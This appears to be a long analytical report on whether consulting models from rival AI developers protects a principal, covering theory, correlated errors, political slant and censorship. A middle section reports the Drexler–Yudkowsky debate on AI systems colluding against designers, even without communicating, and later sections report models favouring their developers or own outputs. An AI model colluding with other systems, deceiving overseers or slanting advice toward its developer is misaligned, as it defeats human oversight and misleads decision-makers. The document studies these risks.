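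In the treatment example, the smallest possible ε is 0.75, so the theorem guarantees the patient an average of 5.5. That rules out a market in which every such patient takes B, but not one in which they all take A. The loss of a strong guarantee does not prove that patients would be misled. A's developer prefers that a patient take nothing (7) rather than B (5), and B's developer prefers nothing (7) to A (6), so each has a reason to expose the other's product. If the developers cared only about sales, that reason would disappear. Each would be indifferent between a rival's sale and no sale, so nobody would have a reason to argue for taking neither treatment.

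In another version of the game, the user evaluates all the models and then consults only the best one. The same 2ε guarantee holds, and it no longer depends on whether an aligned adviser could lead her to her ideal action. Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues had found a similar contrast in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020). Advisers reveal everything when they compete to be the only one heard, but a decision-maker who hears them all sometimes gets less. Their result requires each adviser to have some chance of sharing the decision-maker's interests exactly.

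This complicates the case for consulting a panel. Hearing several advisers can help catch honest mistakes, but the clearest protection against slanted advice comes from making developers compete for a single contract. A principal might get some of both protections by choosing panel members through strict evaluation and replacing those that do badly, although none of these theorems covers that arrangement.

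Another theorem covers a user who can learn only approximately what her options are worth. She must report her current estimates honestly in every round and choose with some randomness, favouring the options that look better. Her information and the advisers' must also overlap more than they complement each other. The bound on the number of rounds is very loose. For three options, estimates accurate to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 10% risk of failure, the formulas in the proof give about 90 trillion rounds. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

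### How plausible the assumptions are

Collina and colleagues suggest that the market condition could arise by accident. If every developer tries to serve the user and misses at random, the misses average out. With three actions, ten possible states, an ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula shows that 355 models with independent deviations would be enough. Fewer might do, but far fewer than 355 developers make leading models, and shared training data makes independence doubtful. Adding developers also would not remove a bias that they all share.

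Their experiments mostly test whether a weighted combination of models can match a user's preferences better than any one model. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under an "everyday person" prompt, which served as the user, while 100 rewordings of that prompt served as the advisers. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. In a test on film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average rating, it had about 75% less. A plain average of the advisers did poorly, and on films it did worse than the best single adviser. The team also compared nine language models with people's answers to opinion surveys, and the best combination came closer than any one model.

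In the first two tests, all the "developers" were the same model given different prompts. The team also measured average error, but the theorems require the error to be small for every action and state. So the results make the condition more believable but don't establish it for any real market.

The team also computed equilibria for up to six advisers, using small tables of payoffs that were either made up or based on film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases adding a second adviser brought a significant gain. The version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for the machine-learning conference ICML adds that competition did not always help when the market condition failed. No language model tried to persuade anyone in these simulations, so they check the mathematics but provide little evidence about how companies behave.

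The theory also assumes that developers reach equilibrium, that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, and that models keep to a fixed policy. Collina and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a model's trained parameters stay fixed after deployment, but they expect it to weaken as AI systems retain more memory between conversations. *Truthful AI Advisors* rejects it for present models because they answer after seeing the question and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. If so, cheap talk describes the situation better, and the less encouraging results of Crawford and Sobel and of Krishna and Morgan apply. A principal can come closer to meeting the assumption by insisting on a fixed model version and testing it before relying on it.

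### Many users with different goals

A developer serves many users who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to this case and find that the outcome depends on whether developers can treat users differently.

If developers can personalise their advisers, a version of the market condition applied to each user separately is enough to protect everyone. Each developer's interests must divide into separate parts for separate users, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser that knows only what all the developers know. Personalisation can help a developer with no competitors manipulate users, but when developers compete, a rival can win over a badly served user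 by making a better offer to her alone.

If every user gets the same model, the protection can disappear. The paper constructs a case with two developers and two users, in which each developer would like one user to be informed but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Neither developer can inform one user without informing both, so both reveal nothing. For example, two AI companies, each close to a different government, might rather leave both governments uninformed than help the wrong one. In another constructed case, a developer stops revealing anything once a second user arrives, and the first user's expected utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

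A stricter condition restores the guarantee for shared models, at least when a developer can reveal everything it knows. Each developer's own interests must be close to a weighted sum of the users' interests. Collina and colleagues tested this on the same opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users, and found it harder to satisfy, with fitting errors roughly 30–40% larger. A single model often gave some group almost no weight, and adding one or two more improved the coverage of the worst-served group by orders of magnitude.

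Open-weight models and models accessed anonymously both count as shared models here. A government that hides its identity from vendors to keep its deliberations secret therefore loses the stronger guarantee.

### Whether the advisers could collude

All these results assume that each adviser acts alone. In the treatment example, the two developers' payoffs total 15 if the patient takes A and 14 if the patient takes nothing. If A's developer paid B's developer 1.5 to keep quiet, each would end up with 7.5 instead of 7. The patient would lose a point and would see two rival advisers agree.

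Companies can agree to collude, and regulators can look for such deals. Drexler's argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* concerns collusion between the AI systems themselves, including systems far more capable than people. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder.

| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the scheme |
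| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, little visibility |
| All systems know these circumstances | Systems lack that knowledge |

Drexler argues that good engineering produces the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. Designers use several systems to get better proposals and varied critics to find faults in them. They run a fixed model afresh on each problem, so the systems build up no shared history, and they limit connections between components to keep the overall system manageable.

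A panel of commercial advisers meets only some of these conditions. The principal can question the advisers separately and keep each consultation self-contained. But the panel is small, and its members may have been trained on similar text, which may well describe panels of AI advisers. The risk from collusion also depends on how the principal combines the answers. Under a majority vote, three colluding advisers out of five can decide the outcome. If the principal instead investigates every serious objection and is able to judge it, one honest adviser can expose the other four.

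Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that if twenty systems are much smarter than their designers and would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris for the designers to expect to stop them. The systems might not even need to communicate. Each could predict how the others would probably reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. Yudkowsky also objected that AIs set to catch one another's deceptions have to reason about minds and deceit. He would rather build a system that never thinks about such things.

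Drexler replied that this was no argument against the actual proposal. He said critics were dismissing a whole family of promising designs by appealing vaguely to how smart the systems would be, and he thought such a broad dismissal required something like a proof. He also rejected the picture of twenty minds with their own goals, arguing that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent with goals beyond that task. Yudkowsky did not expect a proof in either direction. He agreed that one could probably keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what good those systems would do before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could design and test defences, so that defenders would be prepared before the stronger ones arrived.

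Other critics raised practical problems. Copies of one model might cooperate with each other, companies will connect their models to the internet, and large language models share a great deal of knowledge. Drexler replied that he claimed only that some workable arrangements resist collusion, so examples of arrangements that don't resist it don't refute his claim. One critic found this standard unhelpful, since people choosing a safety method need to know how likely it is to work. The critic has a point when it comes to buying advice. A laboratory can give its systems different training and opposed tasks, but a ministry has to choose from the few models on sale.

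Copies of a model will give the same deceptive answer to the same question without communicating with each other, and Drexler conceded that for some purposes the designer must count them as one source.

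## Tests of whether rival developers' models make the same mistakes

Software engineers studied a version of this question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and accepts the majority's output. The method assumes that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification and under instructions not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared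 the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and on two cases eight versions failed. Using programmers from two universities did not help much. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

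Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method is attracting attention again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

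### Wrong answers in common

Good models agree on the questions they get right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The figures were 42% and 13% on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

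Random picking is a low standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The 60% also leaves out questions that only one model missed. Among questions that at least one of two models missed, an average pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. Together, the Helm figures imply that a second company's model would repeat roughly a third of the first model's mistakes and give a different answer on the rest. If the errors were unrelated and the wrong options equally tempting, it would repeat about a tenth. A second opinion was therefore useful on these exams, but less so than if the models' errors had been independent.

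The team then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on wrong answers. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 14. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. In both datasets, more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers even after the team allowed for who had made them. A principal who picks the best adviser from each company may therefore be picking the advisers with the most similar mistakes.

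Models from different companies don't always err independently. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A shared supplier or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could produce such a match, but the data don't identify the cause.

The third dataset, which was closer to a practical decision, had twenty models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings. Measured against those ratings, the models' errors had a typical correlation of about 0.65, although this counts differences of taste as errors. The researchers also simulated twenty employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared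 with 0.3% if the employers' choices were unrelated. Some of the applicants who got none may have been unsuitable.

A more diverse set of models did not always lead to better decisions. In a simulated job market, employers hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost diversity.

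Shared errors also affect models used as adjudicators. When Kim and colleagues used a company's strongest model to mark other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was often especially large for models from its own company.

### What happens when a panel votes

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

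The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if each model had kept the same accuracy but erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

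The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. If the models' errors had been independent, about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong, rather than one in eleven. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies (0.39 on average) as between models from the same company (0.44). Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the panel's effective number of independent models fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2%. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had almost no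 effect.

Weighting the judges' votes did not solve the problem either. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. Another weights each judge by its past accuracy. Across four tests, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple vote on another. On three of the four tests, the first two methods also did worse than the best single model.

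Kohli estimates that panels of people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task, roughly twice as many as the models. But the comparison favours the people. Each simulated panel consisted of ten labels drawn at random from those people had given to a pair, so its members could share an error only to the extent that the pair misled people in general. The majority view of the same people also defined the right answer, so they could never be wrong as a group. On an ambiguous pair, a model's "error" might be a reasonable minority reading. However, the models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap.

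Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that an entire panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in one pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set (3.3%) and 6 of 200 hard exam questions (3.0%). A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. These counts are small, however, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

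*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a larger set of unanimous errors. Four models answered 3,000 yes/no questions about features of the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

### Estimates and forecasts

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of quantities, which many decisions depend on. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the effective-number formula, two answers from the same model are equivalent to 1.05 independent estimates, two from different models to 1.26, and thirty from thirty different models to only 1.65. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap.

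*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the usual formula gives 1.2.

Spiro asked about events that had already happened, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions, 27% of the total, on which all three models were nearly certain and right. Leaving those out raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.78, so leaked answers probably did not cause the correlation.

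A bigger problem is that Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Suppose three people forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and each gives a probability of heads near 50% that varies by about 10 points for unrelated reasons. All three will be about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96 even though none of them has made a real mistake. Some of the correlation between the models must come from this effect, but Spiro did not calculate how much. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters for comparison, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

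The evidence that the models share a bias is stronger. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. But the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models saw only the question and its background and had to reply with a single number.

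Spiro also found that the models were most biased on roughly the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT's release, which could mean that the models learned those biases from human writing. That comparison used only five topic categories.

### Whether difficult questions explain the overlap

Two models may agree because both tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, as two students who have never met would. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier work made too little allowance for this. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. The method assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then predicts how often two models would agree if nothing else connected them. Once difficulty was included, most of the excess agreement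 shrank sharply, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, so he was partly re-examining his own result.

However, the difficulty scores come from the same models' answers, so the measure of shared error can miss a misconception that the models share. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the method rates the question as difficult. It also treats each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose is rated as hard to reject.

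When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to err almost independently. As they added other companies' models, OpenAI's began to look correlated, because the larger group set a broader standard for what counted as difficult. The team also proves that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent. On Hugging Face, the models formed clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them and how, so the team concludes that some of the correlation there is real. On Helm, the team could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their similarity.

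Researchers can get around this by measuring difficulty with people or other models instead of the models being tested. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among people, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with finer categories. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two AI responses is better, and measured difficulty by how well open-weight models did. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers. Both results suggest that leading models share mistakes on questions that others do not find especially hard.

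Why advisers make the same mistake doesn't matter to a principal deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer. Knight and Leveson made the same point about software in operation, where it matters only that programs fail on the same input. The cause does matter when the principal looks for a remedy. If a question is hard for everyone, better evidence might help, but another adviser probably won't. If it is hard only for models with similar training, a human expert or a different kind of model could catch the error.

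### Finding advisers that err differently

Some combinations of models seem to have much less correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The correlation among Google's Gemini models was 0.40, about the same as between leading models from different providers. The open-weight judges were less accurate on that test, so adding one would mean accepting more false alarms in exchange for more independent errors.

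Results from one task may not carry over to another. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair on Kohli's panel, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported a correlation of only 0.12 between their deviation scores across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 for a cluster of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a principal cannot look up one general figure for how independent two developers' models are.

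Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of shared mistakes that could be measured without an answer key. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then took one response from each of two models and measured how much space a text compressor saved by storing the two together instead of separately. A large saving means the two texts share patterns. To remove the saving that comes only from using the same characters, the researchers repeated the test with the characters scrambled and subtracted the result.

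The researchers compared differences in the models' writing with how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted shared failure.

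The relationship is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, and even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would predict. The chance level accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder than others. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel more accurate. For now, the measure might help a principal spot advisers that are suspiciously alike, but it cannot be used to establish that two advisers are independent.

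### How close the tests come to real advice

| Study | Task | Newest models named |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Exam questions, résumé scoring | Llama 3.3 (2024) |
| Spiro | Forecasts of real events | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences, comparing responses | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 (2025) |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | Exam questions | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) |
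| Tieman and Markou | Ten benchmarks, mostly exams and puzzles | GPT-5.6 (2026) |

Of the tasks tested, forecasting is closest to high-stakes advice, because it requires judgment under uncertainty and can later be checked against events. Estimating quantities is similar, though the study of it used only small models. Scoring résumés resembles the routine decisions of a large organisation, and comparing two responses resembles adjudication. Exam questions and sentence pairs have little in common with the problems a minister faces. Their answers are short and come from a fixed list, so two models that are both wrong are more likely to give the same answer.

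None of these studies gave several models the files on a real decision, time to research it and a request for options with reasons. The models' mistakes could overlap more or less in that setting. Models that search the web may all find the same misleading report, while a principal's documents could fill a gap in what they all know. A long answer may also include a warning that a one-letter or numerical answer would leave out.

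The clearest forecasting result comes from 2024 models, and the models on sale in late 2026 are newer than any in the table. The 2026 studies still found shared failures. If Kim and colleagues' pattern continues, better models will make more similar errors, but fewer of them. Kohli's panel already shows both effects. When the models judged which of two responses was better, their error correlation was 0.44, higher than on the sentence pairs, yet their majority was right 92.7% of the time.

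## Tests of the slants that developers' models carry

A slant is a consistent lean in a model's answers towards a political position, a company or a state. In the exam studies, researchers could mark answers against a key, but no key exists for how favourably a model should describe a president or how hard a country should respond to a border clash. Researchers therefore check answers against lists of known false claims, ask people how slanted the answers look, or compare models with one another, which reveals a lean only if some of the models don't share it.

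### Political lean

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from eight countries by asking them to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden, rather than asking for political opinions. Each model wrote its descriptions in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The researchers then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer probably viewed the person, from very negative to very positive. They averaged the ratings of people associated with particular positions, such as support for the European Union.

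The models' ratings differed clearly by the developer's region. American models answering in English gave more favourable ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese gave more favourable ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from developers in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more favourably, and xAI's Grok did the same for those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. The language of the question also changed a single model's ratings, so a principal can learn something about an adviser's slant by asking the same question in two languages.

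The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 ratings, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. An article from Stanford's business school adds that the models came from eight companies and that people saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

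The two studies rank the developers differently. Americans saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, but Google's Gemini was the most progressive American model in Buyl and colleagues' test. Both results could be right, since Buyl and colleagues looked at descriptions of figures from around the world, the other study looked at answers about American policy, and the model versions were not all the same. But a ministry that wanted to balance a left-leaning adviser with a less left-leaning one would choose different companies depending on which study it read.

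More recent work suggests that a model's slant may also depend on how its developer releases it. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed models, which only the developer can run or alter, scored as much more culturally progressive than open-weight ones. The researchers also had models classify news articles by political lean. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right. An official who asks an adviser to sort the press by political lean could therefore get a distorted picture even if the adviser never states a political view.

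For an American official, then, a second American chatbot will probably lean the same way as the first relative to what the public considers neutral, though it may lean more or less strongly. Changing the instructions might help more than switching developers. Westwood and colleagues found that asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans. That makes the answers more acceptable to readers but not necessarily more accurate, since a true statement can look partisan to someone who dislikes it.

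### Why questionnaires and open answers disagree

Many earlier studies gave models a political questionnaire and counted the answers. Buyl and colleagues object that people rarely use models this way, and that the answers depend heavily on wording and the order of the options. A questionnaire also covers only the dimensions chosen in advance, so one that measures only left against right will miss differences in views on China. Questionnaire results may differ from a model's ordinary answers because a developer can train the model to give balanced or evasive answers to obviously political questions, and that training may not affect the adjectives it uses when someone asks who a politician is.

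Open-ended answers are closer to real advice, but a person or model has to score them, and that scorer can have a slant too. In Buyl and colleagues' test, each model scored its own descriptions. A model that always writes warmly about a certain kind of politician might score that warmth as neutral, which would make its slant look smaller than it is. Human raters' own politics can also affect their scores.

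A principal could avoid some of these problems by testing advisers on past decisions like the ones it faces and checking what each adviser recommends, which facts it includes and which options it leaves out. This would take longer than a questionnaire but would measure slant in the kind of advice the principal needs.

### Whether values converge as models improve

*Utility Engineering*, a paper by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested whether models have consistent preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each model answered each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. The researchers then gave each outcome a score, or utility, chosen to best predict the model's choices. For GPT-4o, these scores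 correctly predicted 92% of the choices held back for testing, compared with about 50% for a model that picked at random.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger and more capable models had more similar utilities, even across developers, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. On 150 US policy proposals, the models also clustered tightly compared with American politicians. The models shown included Grok 2, whose owner has often accused rivals of left-wing bias.

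Some of this convergence may only reflect models becoming more coherent. The smallest models chose too inconsistently to resemble any other model closely, so similarity would have risen with coherence even if the models' underlying values had been alike all along. The politicians' positions came from another language model imitating them. The models also date from GPT-4o's generation, so the trend may have changed since. Still, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in wrong answers, so better advisers from rival companies may be more alike in their preferences as well as their mistakes.

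Developers can change a model's preferences, so convergence isn't inevitable. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with language models and trained a small Llama model to match its preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and it moved away from the cluster. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers what might happen if companies made such choices on purpose. Models could compete to offer different, informed political views, or they could become media outlets that billionaires control. The first outcome would suit a principal who wants a varied panel. The second would also produce a varied panel, but the principal would have to know whose views it was hearing.

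### Models that favour their own answers

One form of self-preference is that a model rates its own text too highly, which matters when a model serves as adjudicator. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by themselves, by one another and by people. The models could often tell which summaries were their own, and they tended to score those higher. When the team trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference increased roughly in proportion.

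A model may prefer its own summary partly because that summary is better, but at least part of the preference is a mistake. The models that marked exams for Kim and colleagues often overrated their own companies' models, even though the questions had known answers.

Many models may favour their own answers, but consulting a rival can still expose this bias because each model favours a different author. If an OpenAI model and a Google model each rank the other's answer second, the principal can see that each is favouring its own. An adjudicator from a third developer avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though it may still favour the answer closest to what it would have written. The principal can also remove the advisers' names, but that won't help much if the adjudicator recognises their style.

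### Models that favour their developers

A model may also promote its developer's products, executives or policies. In *DarkBench*, Kran and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google for several kinds of manipulative behaviour, including brand bias, and found that some favoured their developers' products. A rival's model can expose this bias, but it may praise its own developer's product, so a ministry choosing between two vendors should not expect either vendor's model to settle the choice.

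In July 2025, the Associated Press and other outlets reported that users had found Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, sometimes searching for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok looked up Musk's statements and then answered "Israel". xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had therefore looked for what the company or Musk might think. The company said it had changed the model's instructions.

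According to xAI, nobody had told Grok to look up Musk's views; the model inferred that it should from the fact that xAI had built it. A developer can therefore influence an adviser's answers without anyone at the company intending it. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches. If training had instead taught the model to agree with Musk, there would have been no search to see, and a principal would have had to find the pattern by comparing Grok's answers with other models' answers and with Musk's stated views.

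Such a comparison can detect a slant towards views peculiar to one company's owner, but not towards interests that all AI companies share. Few published studies measure slant towards those shared interests, which is unfortunate for governments because they regulate the companies.

### State censorship

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives absolute rates for the newest of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, which agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones in one dataset.

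CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with an expanded set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had a similar score in Chinese. An official who tests a Chinese model in English could easily conclude that it has little slant, then use it to analyse Chinese documents in Chinese, where the slant is strongest.

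CAISI has a stake in the result. It takes its instructions from the US government's AI plan, and its press release quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its test also contains only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat US government narratives. A later CAISI report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, covers capability and cost but not censorship, so these scores are for models that their developers have since replaced.

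*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found that Chinese models were much more likely than others to refuse questions about Chinese politics, and that when they did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. The peer-reviewed study *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared how four leading models rated world leaders, and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

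NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots with false claims that serve the Chinese government. Its results show why a developer's nationality is a poor substitute for testing:

| Chatbot | Share of answers that repeated false claims, English and Mandarin combined |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 40% |
| Mistral | 38% |
| You.com | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 13% |

The French Mistral and the American You.com did almost as badly as DeepSeek. Across all the chatbots, NewsGuard reports rates of 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because some of the test prompts assumed the claim was true and others imitated people trying to get around the models' safeguards.

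A separate audit, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), found that five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. One claim the auditors counted as false was that Taiwan is part of China, but the dispute over that claim is about sovereignty as well as facts.

State censorship is among the easiest slants in this section to expose by consulting another developer's model. Models from different developers differ widely in how much they censor, and a question about the Tiananmen Square killings will usually separate a censored model from an uncensored one. A refusal is easy to notice even without a second model. Omissions are harder to notice because a fluent summary of a Chinese policy gives no sign of what is missing until the principal reads another summary. Whether the censorship survives when a government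 runs the model itself or retrains it is a separate question.

### Advice in an international crisis

The tests closest to high-stakes government advice come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in each role. Each model chose a course of action for the country it was advising. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The developer doesn't fully explain these differences, because in scenarios with three options, Llama 3.1 8B chose force about 26 percentage points more often than Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B.

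The models also shared some tendencies. They generally recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the seven recommended force to the US and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. A British minister consulting these models would have received more aggressive advice than an Indian one. Comparing the models' answers would not have revealed this unless somebody also changed the country's name.

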